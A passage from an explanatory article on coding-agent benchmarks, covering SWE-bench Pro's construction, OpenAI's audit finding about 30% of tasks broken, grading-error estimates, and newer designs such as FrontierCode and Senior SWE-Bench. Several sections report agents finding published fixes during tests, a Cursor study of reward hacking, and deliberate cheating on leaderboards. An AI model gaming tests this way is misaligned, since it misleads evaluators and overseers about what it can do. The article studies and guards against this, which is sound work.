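The open-source projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which let anyone copy and change the code but require a company that distributes a program built from it to release that program's source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. But companies can still get the code from public websites, and may believe that the licence doesn't apply to training. In its February study, OpenAI found some contamination on SWE-bench Pro, although no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory.

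The held-out tasks also come from public code. They are meant to show whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks, which would make scores rise faster on the public set than on the held-out one. The startups' code is much better protected because Scale AI bought it and has never released it, but this means outsiders can't check those tasks for faults.

Every gold patch in SWE-bench Pro changes at least 10 lines, and the average patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues count 161 tasks among the 500 in Verified that need only one or two lines changed. Pro's public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than 100 of them, whereas Django supplied over a third of the original SWE-bench.

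### Writing down what the tests require

Scale AI collected the tasks from commits, the saved steps in a project's history. It looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature and included tests for the change. Commit messages are often too short to explain a change, so people wrote each task's description from the messages, pull requests and issue discussions they could find.

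A description has up to three parts. The problem statement resembles an ordinary issue. The requirements give more detail on how the program should behave, and the interface lists any new functions and classes that the tests use.

The people who wrote the requirements based them on the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. If OpenAI had followed this rule for Verified, the requirements for pylint 4551 would have included the function name `get_annotation`. Scale AI's reviewers could repair vague tasks, which OpenAI's reviewers could only remove.

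Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The problem statement calls for Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no data on a book. The requirements add the name of the function that must do the lookup, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. They also require the program to log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several matches.

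Engineers built the Docker environments by hand and ran the tests on each gold patch several times to check that the results were stable. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. These steps help keep the tests from rejecting correct fixes, but none was designed to find wrong fixes that pass the tests.

To see how much the extra text mattered, Deng and colleagues ran two models without it:

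| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but the requirements also make the programming easier. In the Open Library task, the requirements specify where the new code goes and how to handle multiple matches, and a model without them could get either wrong. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. If the tests were the only cause, they would have rejected about two-thirds of GPT-5's correct fixes.

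Outside critics have objected that the requirements give away too much of the solution. A model that receives them has less to infer from the bug report, so its score depends more on how well it follows a specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up tests whether models can carry out a detailed request, which is a separate skill from resolving ambiguity. Programmers do sometimes get specifications like this, so the tasks aren't necessarily unrealistic.

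A second complaint is that the requirements often include details that no test checks. This flaw is harder to defend, because a patch can omit part of the request and still pass.

### Why the first scores were so low

On Scale AI's first SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, GPT-5 led with 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 22.7%, when the best models were scoring over 70% on Verified. The gap of about 50 points can't all be attributed to memorized answers on Verified, because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also harder. They need longer changes in more files, and Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as the number of files grew.

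Disguising the projects in Verified had cost models at most 11 points, so memory could explain only a small part of a 50-point gap.

The limits on each run also held the first scores down. GPT-5 solved 23.3% of tasks at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 steps and $2 of computing per task. At high effort with the same limits, it solved 25.9%. In those runs it submitted no patch on 394 of the 731 tasks, so the score doesn't show whether it could have solved many of them.

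Scale AI later removed the cost limit and allowed 250 steps. GPT-5 with high effort then solved 41.8% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%.

Scores on the startups' code are a rough check for contamination in the public set. GPT-5 with high effort solved 15.7% of the commercial tasks, 10 points below its score on the public tasks under the tight limits. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%, 5 points below its public score, a gap that chance could explain for sets of this size. Some of GPT-5's drop may come from memorization of the public tasks, but the startups' code may simply be harder.

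### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

According to OpenAI's report on the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure matches Anthropic's published result for Claude Mythos 5, which was averaged over five runs. Anthropic's table also lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2%.

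By then the gap between the two benchmarks had also shrunk. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified, 15 points above its score on SWE-bench Pro. One would expect the gap to shrink if it had come mostly from difficulty, but SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had also been online for months, so models could have learned some of the answers.

The 57-point rise overstates how much the models improved because the test conditions changed. Scale AI produced the first score under its tight limits, while Anthropic ran Mythos 5 in its own set-up at maximum effort. Measured from GPT-5's 41.8% without the cost limit, the rise is about 38 points.

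The scaffold also affects the score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, compared scaffolds in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Together with Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the current version of Scale AI's leaderboard, it gives four scores for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting:

| Who ran the test | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 50.5% |
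| CAIS | Codex | 54.7% |
| OpenAI | Its own set-up | 57.7% |
| Scale Labs | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by almost 9 points. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a 25-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2.

Some agents also found the published fix during the test instead of working it out, a problem known as run-time leakage. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that blocking access to the fix lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, but changed the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. SWE-bench's maintainers had already fixed a similar leak in their own environments.

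### How OpenAI audited the 731 tasks

OpenAI's audit of Verified had covered only the 138 tasks that one model failed to solve consistently. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI started with all 731 public tasks and used both AI agents and human reviewers.

1. An automatic filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks, or 39%, as possibly broken.
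2. Agents based on Codex investigated the flagged tasks. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which helped them tell whether a missing detail was really missing or a programmer could find it in nearby code. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This route judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
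3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the same 286 tasks. They first formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch, and only then consulted the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Both groups worked from the same 286 tasks, so they must both have judged at least 163 of them broken, or 22% of the public set. The overlap is probably larger.

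OpenAI also compared the kinds of fault that the two groups found. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories that the agents' route assigned. Agreeing on what was wrong with a task is harder than agreeing that something was wrong. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did. They excluded 37 of the 286 tasks from the final count, perhaps because the faults were minor or the votes were split, but "not broken" was not their most common label for any task.

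The two reviews weren't completely independent. The engineers knew a filter had flagged every task they saw and could read its reasons before finishing, which could have made them quicker to find fault. On the other hand, nobody gave the remaining 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the audit would have missed any broken tasks among them.

At the pace of OpenAI's 2024 review, the filter cut the work for five engineers from about 1,620 hours for all 731 tasks to about 640 for the 286 it flagged. The real figures were probably higher because these tasks are longer. Unlike Oliva and colleagues' SPICE, OpenAI's agents could run code and study failed attempts.

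OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, since its GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model on this benchmark. But the audit showed that OpenAI had been wrong to recommend the benchmark, and others had already reported similar faults.

### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four categories:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
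| Overly strict tests | They demand a detail that the description doesn't give | Too low |
| Underspecified description | It leaves out behaviour that the tests check and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Too high |
| Misleading description | It contradicts the tests or points towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |

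The first two are what OpenAI called narrow and wide tests in its earlier audit. Scale AI had written its requirements to prevent both, but evidently left out some of the details that the tests check.

People rewriting the descriptions could also introduce new mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

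The agents and engineers differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) for the agents' route. Even the higher figure may be too low, since weak tests are harder to notice than strict ones.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, but Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks.

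Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. Of the 249 tasks the engineers counted as broken, 69 mainly had this fault. The other 180 had faults that would usually cause correct fixes to fail. A model that failed all 180 and passed everything else would score 75%, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 36 of them. By the agents' count of such tasks, it must have passed at least 26.

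As on Verified, a model can pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering what the developers chose, or by finding their fix during the run. The scores alone don't show which happened.

A high score on a broken benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the audit was wrong or that the model cheated, but the benchmark's faults make the remaining failures hard to interpret. Mythos 5 failed about 144 tasks, fewer than the number with faults that tend to get correct fixes rejected, so those faults could account for a large share of its failures.

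### Datacurve's measurement of grading errors

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had published its own estimate of the grading errors by May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected |
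|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve's own website gives the figures for SWE-bench Pro as 8% and 25%.

These are estimates of a and r in the score formula given earlier. With a at 8.5% and r at 24%, the two errors cancel for a model that truly solves about 26% of the tasks, so the first scores on SWE-bench Pro would have been about right. Later scores would be too low. For example, GPT-5.5's 58.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 74%.

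At these rates, even a perfect model would score 76%. Mythos 5 scored higher than that, so the tests rejected at most 20% of its correct fixes. Datacurve's figure is an average over ten configurations, and the tests will reject fewer fixes from a model that correctly guesses or has memorized the developers' choices.

The sample is also small. All 30 attempts at a task use the same tests, so one bad test can affect many of them. If the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, the 24% could be off by about 15 points in either direction. The language model that judged the patches may also have made mistakes, since SPICE and similar tools often misjudged tests.

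Datacurve has an interest in making SWE-bench Pro look bad, and its website describes the benchmark's tasks as "single-file changes", although the average gold patch edits 4.1 files. Still, its finding that more faults reject correct fixes than let wrong ones through is credible, because OpenAI found the same using a different method.

### After the retraction

OpenAI did not recommend a replacement for SWE-bench Pro. It argued that issues and pull requests are poorly suited to benchmarks because people wrote them to collaborate, often settling the details in long discussions. It called on experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

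Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied published fixes. The Decoder reports that the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, which changed the order of the leading systems. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

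Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. In October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard page didn't mention the audit and still described the benchmark as a rigorous and realistic evaluation. The page's text also put top models' scores at around 23%, but the ranking below it listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first with 61.5%.

Other developers continued to use SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a scientific AI model, includes it among its tests, with the environment changed so that agents could not find the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, still has a section on the benchmark and adds one on DeepSWE, but no longer lists SWE-bench Verified.

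## How newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults (2025–2026)

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro, but other groups were already building benchmarks to avoid the faults of the old ones. Some use tasks too recent for a model to have seen in training. Others reword old tasks, keep new ones secret, or replace fixed tests with graders that can handle unexpected solutions. Most of these designs fix one fault but introduce another, and several come from companies with products to sell.

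### Tasks newer than the model

One defence against contamination is to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, which researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Cornell introduced in 2024, makes this possible by labelling programming contest problems with their contest dates. It scores answers by running tests, as HumanEval does. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, around when it was released, than on earlier ones, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier problems.

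Testing models on problems published after their cutoffs can also change the result of an experiment. Kadam tried ten techniques meant to make models write cleaner or faster code. On HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with Liu and colleagues' extra tests, nearly all of them lowered the accuracy of the two most accurate models, by up to 9.94 points. On contests held after the models' cutoffs, none of the techniques changed accuracy by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and on which the strongest models already score close to the maximum.

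Contest puzzles still require only short, self-contained programs. SWE-bench-Live and the SWE-rebench leaderboard apply the same idea to bug fixes, using automatically built environments to keep up with new GitHub issues. Both grade a patch as SWE-bench does, by running the project's tests.

SWE-bench-Live, from a group led by Microsoft, started in 2025 with 1,319 tasks based on issues opened since the beginning of 2024. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified in the same set-up. Contamination may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's reviewers had removed the worst tasks from Verified, which doubled GPT-4o's score, and the lack of a similar review for SWE-bench-Live could explain much of the difference. The new tasks also come from many more projects.

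Nebius runs every model on the SWE-rebench leaderboard itself, using the same simple scaffold and five runs per model. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model's release. In the first comparison, in 2025, GPT-4.1 was the only model that did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April than on those from January and February. This could be due to contamination or to chance, because each period had few tasks.

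Small monthly sets make scores from different periods hard to compare. Suppose a benchmark adds 50 tasks a month and a model would solve half of all such tasks. Its score for one month has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If one model takes the test in March and another in June, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 20 points, because the two tests share no tasks. Pooling several months reduces the error, but the older tasks may predate the newest model's training cutoff.

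An agent can also find the answer to a recent task during the test, because the fix is usually on GitHub by the time the task enters the benchmark. Testers still have to block access to the fix.

### Old tasks in new words

An easier approach is to reuse existing tasks but change how they read. SchrodingerRepo disguised both the issue and the code to measure memorization. In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) reworded tasks because they thought formal GitHub issues were a poor match for what people type into a coding assistant, where a developer might paste in an error message and ask for a fix.

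A group at Microsoft studied records of how developers used a popular chat-based assistant. It then rewrote issues from SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of Multi-SWE-bench and a private set of C# tasks to match the way those developers wrote, leaving the code and tests unchanged. For some models, scores on the original issues overstated performance by more than 50% in relative terms on the public benchmarks, and by about 10% to 16% on the private one.

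The larger drop on the public benchmarks suggests that familiar issue text may help a model recall the fix. But the private tasks are in a different language, which may account for some of the difference. The rewritten requests also leave out some information. When Chen and colleagues reworded issues for SchrodingerRepo and checked that every requirement survived, scores barely changed, so missing information is a more likely cause of the drop than unfamiliar phrasing.

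That makes scores on the rewritten requests hard to interpret. If an issue gives the exact text of an error message but the chat version leaves it out, a test that checks for that text becomes too strict. A benchmark builder who shortens the request has to recheck the tests, which cancels much of the effort saved.

### Tasks that nobody outside can read

Private tasks give a model less chance to learn the answers in advance, especially if the code is private too. Scale AI had already used startups' private code for one part of SWE-bench Pro, and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark based entirely on private code. Its ten tasks come from codebases that Specific Labs licensed from businesses. They cover work such as billing, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems, and often require changes to several services at once.

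Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on ten tasks, scoring eight attempts per task for each combination, or 640 in total. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). Repeating the attempts makes the result fairly steady for these ten tasks, but they are a tiny sample of business software. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the score has a margin of error of about 22 points as an estimate for similar work.

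Secret tasks can also leak. To test a commercial model, a benchmark's owner normally has to send the tasks to the model's developer and rely on the developer not to train on them.

Outsiders have even less information when a model's developer owns the benchmark. Ganhotra cites the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Anthropic and Cursor have also promoted models with scores on their own private tests. Customers have no way to check how good any of these tests are.

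### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

None of the designs described so far changes how solutions are graded. A new or secret task can still have a test that requires a particular function name or misses half of the bug. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to fix both problems in FrontierCode, released in June 2026.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and set the conditions under which they would accept a change. Some tasks combine several pull requests, and others began as free-form requests. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model also receives the project's rules for testing and style.

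FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

| What is at stake | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs the maintainer's tests, sometimes after a language model has adapted them to the solution |
| Does it break other code or the project's style rules? | It runs the project's own build, test and formatting commands |
| Do the model's new tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they have to fail |
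| Does the change stay within the task? | It applies limits on which files may change and by how much |
| Is the code well designed? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

The first check, a tool called mutagent, addresses over-strict tests by having a language model alter the tests, or the program around them, to fit the names and wording in a submission. For pylint 4551, such a tool could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with the name used in the submission, so that the tests would run normally. The language model might change too much and hide a real fault. Lu and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for mutagent.

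Running the model's tests on the old code is a weak check when a task calls for a new function, because any test that uses the function will fail, even one that checks nothing useful. Raghavendra and colleagues, whose SWE Atlas benchmark includes 90 tasks on writing tests, avoid this problem by starting from working code. They replace the relevant part with code that does nothing, and the model's tests must pass before the replacement and fail after it.

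Some conditions in FrontierCode are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. The rest measure less critical aspects of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted share of the points across all conditions. The main score is the average over all attempts. It can be lower than the percentage of mergeable solutions, which Lu and colleagues call the pass rate, but never higher, because a mergeable solution may still lose points for quality.

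The blockers can be strict. One task in a C++ project requires the model to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text, so ordinary tests would pass. The patch fails the maintainer's conditions because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line.

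Many programmers would agree with the maintainer here, and the task calls for the function in every instance. Other cases will depend more on taste. When METR asked maintainers to review old human patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. A FrontierCode grader applies one maintainer's judgement consistently, but a second maintainer might have judged the same code differently.

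### How Cognition checks the graders

Cognition has each task's author test the grading in two ways. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, a check that OpenAI's 2024 review lacked. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one and sees whether it fails. Devin also looks for ways to cheat the grader.

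Authors also write four solutions of different quality to make sure the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review the task, and either can send it back. Researchers solve a random selection of tasks themselves to test the instructions.

Creating each FrontierCode task takes more than 40 hours, or over 6,000 hours for the full set. That is roughly nine times as long per finished task as OpenAI's review for SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI's developers were reviewing tasks that already existed.

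Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement for FrontierCode, but describe it in two incompatible ways. In one place they call it a reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another a reduction in all grading errors, compared with other leading benchmarks. If the first description is right and Datacurve's estimate of 8.5% for SWE-bench Pro is accurate, FrontierCode would accept about 1.6% of wrong fixes. Nobody outside Cognition can confirm either description, because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

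Language models that grade code quality also need checking. Kadam's review cites evidence that the length of what these judges read biases them. It also found that techniques that optimise one automatic measure of quality often end up gaming it. Raghavendra and colleagues reduce the room for bias by splitting each standard into yes-or-no items. Three experts examine every SWE Atlas task, and an item is removed if at least two of them consider it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

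SWE Atlas's results give a sense of what ordinary tests miss. Its 70 refactoring tasks ask models to reorganise code without changing what it does. On tests alone, every model would pass between 60% and 80% of them. With the experts' conditions included, the best result was 48.57%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Models often created the new structure but left the old, now useless code in place. Scale AI has published the tasks and the instructions for its judge, so other researchers can challenge individual items.

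### FrontierCode 2.0 and its current scores

Claude Opus 4.8 led the first FrontierCode results with 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest tasks) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By September, newer models had passed 50% on Main in a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that the revision scores a run as zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Agents could find solutions even though the task text was private, because the projects are public and many of the original fixes are online.

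Cognition released a harder version on October 27. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the official solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The tasks come from a wider range of projects and include security fixes and performance work. In 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version, the official solution differs from the one the project adopted, often because reviewers had found cases that the project's solution didn't handle. An automated audit also found a security hole in one project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

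The same eight models spread out much more on the new version. These are five of them:

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two weeks later, on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a FrontierCode score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison. Because the tasks are private, Anthropic needed Cognition's cooperation to get a score, and customers who doubt it can't repeat the test.

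Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, which put it within a point of Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored less than half as high on version 2.0 and fell from third to sixth among the eight models.

The figures don't really support the charge that SWE-2 was tuned to the old version of the benchmark, though its drop in score looks like a sign of that. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and Kimi K3 lost about as many points. SWE-2 led it by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over. It also counts in Cognition's favour that it published a result that made its own model look worse. Still, Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode data from Cognition and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

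The stricter grading can wrongly reject more correct solutions, which the leaderboard can't show. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers, and a correct solution has to pass every one. If each blocker independently rejected 1% of correct solutions, a task with seven blockers would reject about 7% of them (1 − 0.99⁷), and a task with ten would reject almost 10%. A longer list of blockers therefore needs more careful checking to stay as accurate as a short one.

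Some of the new conditions also cover things the request doesn't mention. In one kind of task, the description reports a bug in one part of the code, and the model is expected to find and fix the same bug in a neighbouring part too. OpenAI counted tests of unrequested behaviour as faults in its audits. Cognition argues that a good engineer could infer these requirements from the instructions and the surrounding code, and says experienced maintainers have confirmed this. That is reasonable for a duplicate bug, but the criteria are private, so outsiders can't judge how reasonable it is across the benchmark.

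Terminal-Bench 4.0 takes nearly the opposite approach. Cognition quotes a task in which the model must write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions state what the hidden tests compare, which cases they include and that the new program must be at least 5,000 times faster. A model can't fail that task by guessing wrong about what the task's author wanted, but it also doesn't have to work out the requirements itself, as programmers often do.

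### Tests written to fit each solution

In June 2026, Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released *Senior SWE-Bench*, a public benchmark that also uses short requests. Snorkel AI compares one of these requests with the Google Books task from SWE-bench Pro. The Google Books description has 6,008 characters and contains about 39 names from the code. The Senior SWE-Bench request has 639 characters and no code names, and reads like a message to a colleague.

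With so little detail, two good solutions may share no interface that a fixed test could call. Snorkel AI therefore uses a validation agent, a language model that reads each submission and writes tests to suit it. Experts write a recipe for each task, setting out the behaviour to check. Other tasks give the model being tested a user's report of a bug that appears only when the program is running, so the model has to run the software to investigate.

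A "tasteful solve" must pass both the fixed checks and the agent's tests. It must also score above 0.5 on a list of quality criteria, avoid excessive length, and rate more than two out of five both for following the project's practices and for taste. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. All three used the same simple scaffold, which makes their scores easier to compare than most published ones. But the combined figure doesn't separate solutions that don't work from those that work but fall short on taste.

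Tests written on demand can bring back both old grading errors. The agent may accept a submission's mistakes as intended behaviour if it relies too heavily on the submission, or reject a good alternative if it relies too heavily on the official solution. Earlier attempts to generate tests give some reason for concern, since Rajan and the SWE-ABS group both had to discard some of the tests their models wrote.

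A benchmark builder can measure this by giving the agent a mix of solutions known to be right or wrong. Running the agent several times on the same solution would also show whether its verdict depends on which tests it happens to write, a problem SPICE had when it judged tests. Snorkel AI has published its dataset, so others can try both, though future models may also train on the tasks.

### Publishing the evidence behind a score

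Ganhotra's answer, in November 2026, was to change what people publish instead of how they build the tests. His rule is that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, which would accompany the score and contain:

- what human reviewers checked, and which tasks they removed
- the names and other details that tests require but the task doesn't state
- the steps taken against leakage
- how uncertain the score is
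- a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark, if one part is cleaner than the rest

He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. If OpenAI's two audits had left such a trail, anyone could have seen which tasks were faulty and recalculated the published scores without them.

FrontierCode meets part of this standard. Cognition explains how it reviews tasks and averages five runs, and version 1.1 had a rule against looking up answers. It doesn't publish the unstated details that blockers require or the error rates behind the 81%. Publishing these for each task would reveal much of what the company wants to keep out of training data. An outside auditor with private access could check the tasks without making them public, though readers would have to trust the auditor.

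*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for constructing and reporting benchmarks, with two main criteria. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure, so an impossible request or a leaked answer violates it. Outcome validity means that the grading result correctly shows whether the agent succeeded, which a weak test does not ensure.

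One of their examples is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its customers ask for things that company policy forbids, so the right outcome is to leave the records unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves them unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues found that faults like this can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of computer hacking with complicated grading, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

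Someone still has to read each task to judge whether its tests are fair, because a checklist can't settle that. Disclosure has worked best where the maintainers enforce it. After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* required a step-by-step record of every successful run. Other people can now check how a model passed, though someone has to read the records to do so. A run in which the agent found the solution online scores zero, and the maintainers remove any submission that involved deliberate cheating.

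The table compares the designs with ordinary SWE-bench tasks.

| Design | Correct fixes rejected | Wrong fixes accepted | Contamination | Cost of checking | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated tasks | No change | No change | Low until models catch up | Low per task, but continual | Yes |
| Reworded tasks | May increase | No change | Somewhat lower | Low, unless people recheck the tests | Yes, for public sets |
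| Private tasks | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Lowest when the code is private too | High | No |
| Maintainers' conditions (FrontierCode) | Fewer over names, perhaps more over style | Probably fewer | Lower, though many original fixes are public | Over 40 hours per task | No |
| Tests for each solution (Senior SWE-Bench) | Fewer if the agent is reliable | Depends on the agent | Likely to grow | Experts must write and check recipes | Yes |
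| Audit trail | Easier to find | Easier to find | Easier to find | Adds to any design | Yes, if it covers individual tasks |
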